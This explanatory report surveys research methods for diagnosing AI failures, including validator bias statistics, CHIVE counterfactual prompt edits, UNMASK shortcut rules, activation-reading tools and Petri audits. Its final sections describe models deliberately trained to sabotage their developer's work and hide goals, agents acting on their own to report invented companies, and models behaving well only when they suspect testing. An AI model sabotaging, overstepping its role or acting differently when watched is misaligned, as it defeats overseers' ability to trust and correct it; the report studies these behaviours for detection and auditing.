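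Before any human check, D5 keeps only proposals with a p-value of at most 0.001. If all 40,500 to 81,000 proposals had described no real pattern, about 40 to 80 would have passed this filter by chance, a small part of the 3,296 that D5 kept. Yet 8 of the 21 failed the human check, although the team had chosen sample sizes at which most should have passed if the validator's figures were right. Validator errors are a more likely explanation for these failures than chance.

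### How a validator's errors become a finding

The corrections above treat the validator's marks as facts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how a judge's mistakes change a measured share, and the same formula applies to a validator:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

*Sensitivity* is the share of matching items that the validator marks as matching, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-matching items that it marks as matching. If both rates are the same for failures and successes, the validator's errors can shrink a difference between the two groups but can't create one. The measured validity is then the true validity multiplied by (sensitivity − false positive rate). With rates of 90 and 10 per cent, a true validity of 10 points is measured as 8.

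Errors that differ between the groups can make a pattern appear where none exists. In this hypothetical example, the description holds for 30 per cent of each group.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Measured share | 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34% | 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 41% |

With 500 items per group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.34 × 0.66/500 + 0.41 × 0.59/500), or about 3.1 points. The 7-point gap is 2.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.02. A Bonferroni correction for 60 hypotheses would still reject this finding, but with 2,000 items per group the p-value falls to about 0.000005 and the finding passes. More data makes the false pattern look more certain, so the tiny p-values that D5 gets from thousands of texts don't rule out this kind of error.

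Information about which group an item came from can easily bias a validator. Suppose the validator reads an agent's trace to decide whether the agent skipped a check. If the trace ends with a failing grade, the validator is more likely to count an ambiguous step as a skipped check than it would be in a successful run. Developers must therefore hide the group from the validator. They can remove grades and file names that reveal the group, shuffle the two groups together, and submit one item at a time.

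A description can also reveal which group it describes. When D5 compared reviews of two airlines, one of its proposals was "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". This can be true only of American Airlines reviews, however rude the other airline's staff are.

The comparison may be biased even if the validator can't see which traces failed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model's labelling errors can vary with topic and writing style even when its overall accuracy is high. Failed traces may, for example, be longer than successful ones, which gives the validator more chances to find a false match. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), language models' labels give unbiased comparisons only if their errors are unrelated to the variables that researchers compare.

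Fiedler gives a real example in which the two groups are answers from two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.3 percentage points apart on a set of maths questions. When another model, Mistral Large, judged their answers, the gap was 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

Developers can estimate a validator's error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and then correct the measured share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends such a correction for judges:

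true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the failures in the table, this gives (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 30 per cent, which is correct. But if the developers measured the false positive rate only on successes and applied it to both groups, the estimate for failures would be (0.41 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 39 per cent. The false gap would grow from 7 points to 9. In Fiedler's study, a correction with shared error rates favoured the wrong model on biology questions, with high apparent confidence. The labelled sample must therefore include both groups. About 100 non-matching items from each are just enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 10 per cent from one of 20.

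In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They tested 2,361 social science hypotheses with 13 million labels from 18 language models. Even with the best models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong, and missed real differences were more common than false positives. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10 per cent. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Newer models probably label more accurately, though in this study conclusions based on highly accurate models' labels were still at risk of being wrong.

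Developers can avoid the problem when a program can check the pattern. For example, a simple rule would have spotted hyperlinks more reliably than D3's validator did. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each pattern as an executable true-or-false expression.

### Insights Generator: scouts and investigators

Patterns in agent traces are harder to test this way because a single trace can contain tens of thousands of tokens, so a model cannot read a few hundred at once. *Insights Generator* describes a system that Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) built at Scale AI for such collections.

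An orchestrator, itself a language model agent, sends out *scouts* that read samples of traces, typically 50 to 200, and propose hypotheses. The scouts look for missing steps as well as errors. To find a missing step, a scout works out what the agent in a trace would have written if it had taken the step, searches for that text, and compares the traces that contain it with those that don't.

The orchestrator then gives each promising hypothesis to an *investigator*. A cheaper model reads the traces and records whether each one shows the suspected behaviour. The investigator compares failed and successful runs in Python and labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The report is meant to include only confirmed findings, each with its prevalence, quotations from cited traces and, where possible, a fix.

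One report covers an agent's attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It lists "silent computation failures" in 94 of the 112 wrong runs that used Python (84 per cent), meaning the code ran without errors but solved the wrong mathematical problem. This finding partly restates the failure, because if the code runs and the answer is wrong, the code has usually solved the wrong problem. More usefully, the report notes that the agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs and never caught such a mistake, so another check of the same kind probably won't help.

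The investigators test hypotheses on data that includes the traces the scouts read, so the test data is not strictly held out. The main collections contained 236 to 296 traces, and the sample behind a hypothesis could be anywhere from a sixth to most of the data that later confirmed it. The investigators may also use a large subset instead of the full collection, and their instructions call for statistics but don't require a correction for the number of hypotheses. Developers could avoid the overlap by setting some traces aside before the scouts start.

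Manglik and colleagues checked the reports on two benchmarks and found that all 951 cited traces existed and that every figure they could recompute from the recorded outcomes was right. It is harder to check whether a trace shows the described behaviour, and for this they used a language model. It rated about 82 per cent of the findings, from all the systems in the study, as fully supported by the traces it read. The model had access to each run's outcome, so this check wasn't blind either.

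### Comparing the reports

The team also had language models compare whole reports in pairs and choose the more useful one. The strongest competing system was CC Subagents, which uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and has the same division into scouts and investigators but lacks the shared data tools. In the ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, the team first replaced the scouts and investigators with one general type of helper, then removed the helpers altogether. The table shows how often each judge model preferred each system's reports, averaged over two benchmarks.

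| System | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator | 76.0% | 79.9% |
| With one type of helper | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| With the orchestrator alone | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| CC Subagents | 60.7% | 64.3% |

Having helpers made the biggest difference, and separate roles added another 10 to 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the reports but also ran all the systems in the table, so it might have favoured reports that resembled its own. The second judge, GPT-5.4, produced a similar ranking, with rank correlations of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.77 on the three benchmarks. When GPT-5.4 scored the reports on a rubric instead, however, Insights Generator no longer came first.

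These preferences are weak evidence that the findings are true. When Manglik and colleagues removed unsupported findings from four reports, each report's win rate fell, so the judges seem to favour reports with more findings. The team also tested a version without the tool that reads traces and extracts the suspected behaviour. Both judges gave the resulting report the highest rubric score of the five versions tested, although 18 per cent of its findings cited traces that didn't exist. When a coding agent used reports from this version to repair the target, the target solved 19 of 144 tasks, compared with an average of 31 before repair.

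### What engineers did with the reports

In the main test, professional software engineers each used a report to improve an agent's supporting software, such as its prompts and control code. Twelve engineers had 90 minutes for SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, and 16 had two hours for APEX-Agents, which covers long tasks in law, banking and consulting. Half of each group received a report from Insights Generator and half one from CC Subagents, and the engineers didn't know which system had written theirs. The table shows the share of held-out tasks that the agents then completed.

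| Benchmark | Before changes | With CC Subagents report | With Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| APEX-Agents | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On SpreadsheetBench, the gain was 30.4 points with Insights Generator and 16.2 with CC Subagents. The 14.2-point difference has a p-value of 0.016 and a 95 per cent interval of 3.6 to 24.8. On APEX-Agents, the difference was 2.1 points, with a p-value of 0.053. Manglik and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and that everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compares two particular reports more than it compares the two systems. They also tested only one use of the findings, improving an agent's software.

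No engineers worked without a report, so some of the 30.4 points may come from changes they would have made anyway. An automated version of the study suggests that share could be large. A coding agent that saw only the source code, with no traces or report, raised the pass rate on SpreadsheetBench from just over 40 per cent to 80 per cent in one trial and 76 per cent in another. With reports from Insights Generator, the pass rates were 80 and 88 per cent.

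The results of the automated repairs were less clear on APEX-Agents. With Insights Generator reports, the target solved 42 of 144 tasks in its best round, compared with 39 when the coding agent read the raw traces and 35 when it saw only the source code. But the team picked the best round using the test scores, and there were seven rounds to pick from with Insights Generator and only two with the raw traces. If the team had picked the round using the validation tasks, the Insights Generator result would have been 28 tasks, slightly fewer than before any repair. Each figure comes from a single trial, so differences of a few tasks could be noise.

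A report on APEX-Agents cost about $174 with no spending limit. With a limit of $10 or $25, the system ran out of money before it sent out any investigators, so its reports contained untested hypotheses. The repaired target still solved 33 or 34 tasks in its best round, the same as with a $50 limit, which paid for one or two investigators. Testing the hypotheses made no visible difference to the repairs at these budgets.

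### Whether a better agent means a true explanation

Manglik and colleagues treat the agent's improvement as the best measure of a report's quality. They also asked 12 experts to rate each finding in two SpreadsheetBench reports, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 4.25 out of 5 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for CC Subagents. The CC Subagents report scored slightly higher for correctness, but the raters agreed too little for the difference to mean much.

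Improvement is a sensible measure for a developer who wants a better agent, but it is weaker evidence that an explanation is true. The coding agent that saw only source code achieved most of the improvement on SpreadsheetBench without any explanation of the failures. A report with a wrong explanation can also help if it points an engineer to the part of the code that needs fixing. A correct explanation may bring no improvement if the fault is in the model and the engineer can change only the software around it.

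Making a specific change and then reversing it can provide better evidence. During the automated repairs on APEX-Agents, the coding agent added a planning step, and the target began submitting plans instead of answers. The next Insights Generator report identified this failure and pointed to the added step. The target recovered after the coding agent removed the step.

A narrow repair can also test an explanation if developers check which tasks improve, not only the total score. Giving the scheduling assistant calendar software would correct its leap-day errors, but it would also correct errors at the end of any February and most other mistakes in counting days, so the score would rise whichever explanation was true. A one-line reminder of the leap-year rule is a better test. If the leap-day explanation is right, the reminder should correct answers for February 2024. If the assistant instead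 has trouble with the end of every February, it should still get both 2023 and 2024 wrong.

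## Changing the input to test whether a pattern is the cause

A pattern can predict failures on new data without causing them, because the new data often contain the same coincidence as the old. Suppose most of the scheduling assistant's leap-day questions come from one client, who writes dates as 20/02/2024, while other clients spell out the month. The assistant may be misreading the date format rather than mishandling leap days. If the developers split the questions into two halves, both will contain the coincidence, so "crosses a leap day" will predict failures in the held-out half whichever explanation is right. They can test which one is right by rewriting each question with the month spelled out and changing nothing else.

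This kind of edit is easiest to interpret when the right answer stays the same. Changing 2024 to 2023 in the question about 20 February to 5 March changes the right answer from 14 days to 13. The assistant was already answering 13, so the error would disappear even if its behaviour hadn't changed. Adding the sentence "February 2024 has 29 days" keeps the right answer at 14. If the assistant now answers 14, its behaviour has changed, and the extra day is a likely reason.

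An edit can also seem to fix a failure by chance, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the developers choose 31 questions that the assistant just got wrong, but it gets each one wrong only half the time. It will answer about 15 of them correctly on a second attempt, even without an edit. The developers therefore need to collect many responses to both the original and the edited version of each question and compare the failure rates.

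### How CHIVE runs its experiments

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues automated these experiments with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE needs no answer key because it looks for unexpected behaviour in general, including mistakes and odd choices such as turning a light comedy into a story of psychological decline.

The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. It investigates behaviour that scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. This question stays fixed so that the investigator can't redefine the behaviour later to suit a hypothesis. This screening stage took the most manual work. With written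 criteria alone, Claude kept flagging dull and repetitive cases, so the team added a pool of 185 examples.

An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt to test a possible cause, the target answers the new version another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question about each response. Afterward, a judge reads the whole record and scores how well the experiments support the explanation, on a scale from 1 to 10. For the data behind the main results, the team averaged five judge scores per investigation and kept those with an average of at least 8. The judge works independently of the agent, but both run on Opus 4.6 and may miss the same errors.

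### The randomNum case

One investigation began when a user asked Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma often worked through these steps correctly but then stated that the function returns 2 to 9, the range one would expect from the parameter names.

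Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function does, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The table shows the other edits.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
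| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

Testing several edits is much more informative than testing one. If the investigator had renamed only "max", it might have concluded that this word caused the errors, but renaming only "min" also removed most of them. The mistake depends mainly on the two names appearing together. "Upper" and "lower" still cause many errors, so the meaning of the names matters as well as the exact words.

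The investigator also explains its findings in writing, but here the explanation is less reliable than the table. It claims to have refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to be helpful, although asking for bugs halved the error rate. It states that Gemma identifies the range correctly about 97 per cent of the time with neutral names, but under the fixed question, a response that never mentions the range also counts as free of the error. It also says the names override Gemma's own reasoning, a claim about the inside of the model that none of the edits tested.

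Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they use only the measured rates as correct answers in their evaluations. Anyone can check these rates by repeating an edit and counting the responses again. A poor investigator may choose uninteresting edits, but it can't change the rates that result from them.

An experiment on one prompt also doesn't show how widely the cause applies. The edits show why Gemma misread this function, but establishing a failure pattern would require testing whether it also misreads many other functions with misleading names. Some CHIVE investigations do some of this testing. In one, Gemma or another target replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. The investigator found the same behavior in other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

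### Which edits count as evidence

The team turns the experiments into a test by writing claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Edits in between are too uncertain to use. In the randomNum case, renaming both parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The explanatory comment changed it by 13 points, so that claim is false. The request to look for bugs changed it by about 43 points, so it is not used.

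The gap reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences for real effects. If a behaviour's true rate is 50 per cent both before and after an edit, the standard error of the difference between two samples of 30 is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 13 points. Chance would have to produce a difference of nearly four standard errors for such an edit to yield a true claim. About a quarter of such edits would land above 15 points, but the team discards those instead of mislabelling them. The 50-point requirement also means that a behaviour occurring in 30 to 49 per cent of responses can never yield a true claim by disappearing, because it can't fall that far.

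Language models then apply three filters. The first removes vague explanations, such as the claim that several elements of a story together make the model choose a certain name for a character. The second tests stability, because if a character's name changes from Sarah to Anna after any small rewording, an edit that produces the same change reveals little about its cause. In the third, a separate agent receives only a description of the edit, makes it in its own way and checks whether the same result occurs.

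The remaining filter removes *confounded edits*, which change several things at once. An investigator may make them deliberately, or by accident when it rewrites a long prompt. If it moved the assistant's leap-day question to June and also shortened the interval, nobody could tell which change had fixed the answer. The stability and confounding filters each removed about 10 per cent of the claims that reached them. For Gemma, the number of claims fell from 4,433 to 1,294, mostly because the team dropped vague explanations and balanced the numbers of true and false claims.

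An investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees, including 96 cents for the experiments and 75 cents for the five judge scores. A lighter version, with fewer edits, 10 responses per prompt and one judge score, costs about 90 cents but raises the standard error in the example above from 13 to 22 points. Neither cost includes running the target model.

### Predicting the result from activations

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims to test whether tools that read a model's activations help predict which edits will change the behaviour. They gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Other predictors were also allowed up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with described features. No predictor could edit the prompt or the activations, because that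 would amount to running the experiment.

The table shows the area under the curve for claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
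| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. To look for a setting in which the tools would work, the team varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64, but no change in Opus 4.8's score was distinguishable from zero. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, and repeated the test on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and on all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims. The tools still did not help in any of these tests.

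The tools did affect the predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The transcript suggested that the surrounding code had misled Gemma, but the natural-language autoencoder's output mentioned compiler optimisation at every token of the explanation, which pointed to a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and the claim was true.

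In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions led to a wrong prediction. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor given them predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor given only the transcript correctly predicted that it would.

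A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the autoencoder's descriptions rarely included a statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found such a statement for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Reading every token of the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had picked, raised this to just 1.2 per cent. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor.

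Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by only 0.001. The autoencoder mostly made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that did not.

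### Where activation readings may still help

These tools did better in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a target model to hide a secret word or an unusual habit. Such a secret shows up in the activations as concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for those. Ordinary failures usually depend on something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

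Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, commented on the result under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of their summary. He considers the experiment a fair test that the tools could have passed, and he now thinks they are less useful and reliable than he did before. But he expects the tools to help most where experiments on the input are impractical. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested, and never mention this. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion, which is very hard when the harm is a death. Another example is an answer with a flaw too subtle for people to notice, although the model represents the answer as flawed.

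Anthropic uses activation readings for such questions in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a post on their results, Karvonen and colleagues note that these readings often describe what a model believed, rather than predict the effect of an edit. The two are connected, though, because the claim that a model thought bypassing its permissions was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them, and separating what a tool reveals from what a reader could already learn from the transcript.

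The tools may also be less necessary for proposing causes than published successes suggest. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder had pointed to an explanation, including Claude's habit of answering English prompts in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a chatbot can list the right cause among a few others, the harder task is finding out which one is right, and editing the input is the better way to do that whenever it is possible.

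### UNMASK: suspected causes as executable rules

In CHIVE, a language model decides whether each response shows the behaviour and whether an edit changed what it was meant to change. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, uses a program for part of this work. UNMASK looks for *shortcuts*, superficial properties of a text that a classifier uses in place of the intended evidence. Its explainer, GPT-4o, must write each suspected shortcut as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any input.

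The main experiment used sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. A classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators often wrote contradictions by adding a word such as "not", so a model can score well by looking for that word. GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed 625 rules. UNMASK removed duplicates and broken code, then tested 172 rules for association with a label. It corrected for the number of tests, repeated them on held-out data, and kept the ten best rules.

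These ten rules describe the dataset, but a classifier trained on it might use all of them or none. UNMASK therefore edits sentences so that a rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. In an invented example, "The shop never opened" contradicts "The shop was open all day". Changing the first sentence to "The shop stayed shut" removes the negation word but keeps the contradiction. The program confirms that the rule no longer holds, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. UNMASK counts the rule as a cause if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

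The targets were the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten rules. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the rule is true.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| The second is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
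| The second contains a negation word | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| One has a word like "all", the other a word like "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

UNMASK confirmed nine of the rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. Analyzing the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

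A strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence of this, but it is weak support. The average drop was close to that of the confirmed negation rule, and this rule failed the test because only 27 edited pairs were available. The researchers calculate that a test of that size would detect such an effect about a third of the time, so BERT may well use this shortcut too.

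In film reviews, words such as "superb" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 rules that UNMASK could test on two review datasets had a measurable effect. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so they probably replaced one word of praise with another, and BERT responded to both in the same way. These words are legitimate evidence of the opinion, so a method that reported them as shortcuts would be wrong.

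Edits that accidentally change the right label could exaggerate the effects. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If one edit in ten changed the label, and each such edit lowered the classifier's probability by 80 points, they would produce an average drop of 8 points, as large as the effect of the negation rule. The actual contribution is probably much smaller, because the five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". For the three rules confirmed only for BERT, the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's probabilities, which would be surprising if the edits had changed the right labels.

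UNMASK also usually removes several shortcuts from a sentence at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each one. In a test on recognising toxic online comments, all ten rules passed when UNMASK removed the shortcuts together, but when it removed them one at a time, the rule about interjections no longer passed for BERT.

### What executable rules gain and lose

A program applies a rule to every item in the same way, which removes the validator errors that can create a false pattern. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program in 93.9 per cent of cases when it judged whether a text contained a simple pattern, but in only 84.8 per cent when the pattern combined two conditions or contained a "not". Developers can also use the rules to repair a model. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to rebalance BERT's training data for toxic comments, and accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy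 rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. An earlier project had reached 70.1 per cent with groups that people labelled by hand.

This certainty applies to the code, which may differ from its description. The rule for negation words matches only lower-case words between spaces, so it is false for "No one came" and for a sentence that ends in "no." UNMASK describes another rule as contradictory absolute terms in both sentences, but the code returns true when exactly one of the sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". Someone who reads only the descriptions would misunderstand what the edits tested.

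Many causes can't be written as rules of this kind. In one CHIVE investigation, Gemma had to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". It invented a story about the actor's secret donations to charity, and the story disappeared when the investigator changed "Crew" to "Fans". The investigator concluded that Gemma had taken "gave" literally because a crew is a specific group that can receive gifts. A line of code can look for the word "Crew", but not for every word that would have the same effect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method misses shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. When they applied its first stages to human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate rules survived for one of the six categories. That category may contain no shortcuts, or only ones the rules can't express.

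The leap-day pattern is easy to validate because a program can read two dates and consult a calendar. For patterns such as "misses sarcasm", developers have to rely on a language model as the validator and measure its errors.

### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

CHIVE's thousands of measured edits can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model one of its own transcripts and a claim that some edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had also run the investigations of itself, so it wasn't just learning from a stronger investigator.

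The trained models were then tested on a task that their training had not targeted. Each prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion on an exam question or the user's own view of a moral dispute, and the models had to predict whether their answer would change without the hint. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the published error rates. Opus 4.8 was given the same transcripts for comparison.

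| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in every case. Before training, the small model almost always answered that removing the hint would change its answer, and the large one almost always answered that it would not. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came close to Opus 4.8 but did not clearly beat it.

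A model might predict itself well because it has information about its own processing that outsiders lack, which researchers call *privileged access*. Or it might have learned from the examples how such a model tends to behave. To distinguish these explanations, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the team found no sign of privileged access. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three families of open models to answer similar questions about themselves. The models improved, but not in ways that consistently looked like introspection.

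Yes-or-no predictions of an edit's effect have little practical use when someone can run the edit and see. A model that could name the cause of its own failure would be more helpful, but training models to do this worked less well. The trained models' written explanations helped weak models predict the effect of edits but made strong models worse at it, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

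*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It adds an *observer* to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role that answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The observer shares the assistant's weights, but its training rewards only accurate answers. In the first stage, it learned from about 50,000 examples to predict the assistant's responses and describe hidden traits in them. In the second, it practised reasoning on multiple-choice questions and on 4,520 questions from a new run of the CHIVE pipeline. For the CHIVE questions, it predicted how often a behaviour would occur after an edit and received a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted rate and *y* the measured one. If the true rate is 0.2, a prediction of 0.3 earns 0.99 and a prediction of 0.8 earns 0.64.

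Across five tests, including ones for lying, cheating on coding tasks and giving in to a user's opinion, the observer reached an average area under the curve of 0.907. An outside model that read the transcript reached 0.828, an activation oracle reached 0.796, and asking the assistant directly reached 0.776. The CHIVE questions probably contributed little to this result, because the observer had already reached 0.907 after the first stage when it answered without reasoning. When it answered with reasoning, the second stage raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the outside model's 0.822 in that format.

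Two larger models from other developers, trained on the first-stage data about Qwen3.6-27B, scored below 0.7. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* treats this as evidence of privileged access, contrary to the CHIVE result. But both models also scored well below the outside model that had received no such training, which makes the comparison less clear. They may have learned the observer's task badly or failed to apply it to new kinds of question. Either could produce the gap without privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues tested their models on new examples of the task they had trained for, which makes their comparison cleaner but narrower.

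## Agents that run their own investigation of a model

CHIVE's investigator chooses its own edits, but an earlier stage picks the prompt and behaviour it starts from. An auditor may start with only a one-sentence suspicion, or just an instruction to find out what is wrong with the target, so it has to get the target to fail before it can explain the failure. It forms a hypothesis, questions the target, revises the hypothesis based on the answers and reports what it found.

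An auditor can test a suspected failure by asking new questions. If it saw the scheduling assistant miscount the days around a leap day, it could immediately ask the same question about 2023, which had no leap day. An explainer with a fixed batch of errors can make that comparison only if the batch happens to include such a question. But the auditor's questions can also cause errors. If it keeps asking "Are you sure it isn't 13?" until the assistant agrees, the transcript contains a wrong answer that the auditor caused.

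### How Petri runs an audit

With Petri, a researcher writes *seed instructions*, which describe in plain language a scenario or behaviour to test. For each seed, the auditor makes a plan, then writes the system prompt and the user's messages, invents tools, and makes up the results when the target uses them. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge then scores each transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so people can read the most worrying ones first.

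In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some targets, working as agents inside invented companies, tried to disclose wrongdoing they found in the files. The researchers then removed one element of the scenario at a time. Scores for this behavior fell the most, or nearly the most, when the system prompt no longer gave the target freedom to act on its own. They also fell when the company's leaders were no longer complicit. Some targets tried to report companies for putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea, so they may have been following a familiar kind of story rather than weighing the harm.

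### Audits before release

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether such an audit would catch a model working against Anthropic. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They used two benign versions as controls. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seeds, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which correctly identified all five within the two hours he was given.

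Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had found evidence against the other two, and the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged it. In one transcript, the target's reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. But the overall reports omitted this evidence, and the average scores looked much like those of the benign models, which also misbehaved erratically.

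Average scores barely reflect rare failures. If 10 of 400 transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the rest score 2, the average is about 2.2. Comparing the models with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less, would have flagged all three saboteurs, but also the two benign models. Having a person read the highest-scoring transcripts worked.

### How the auditor's instructions change the result

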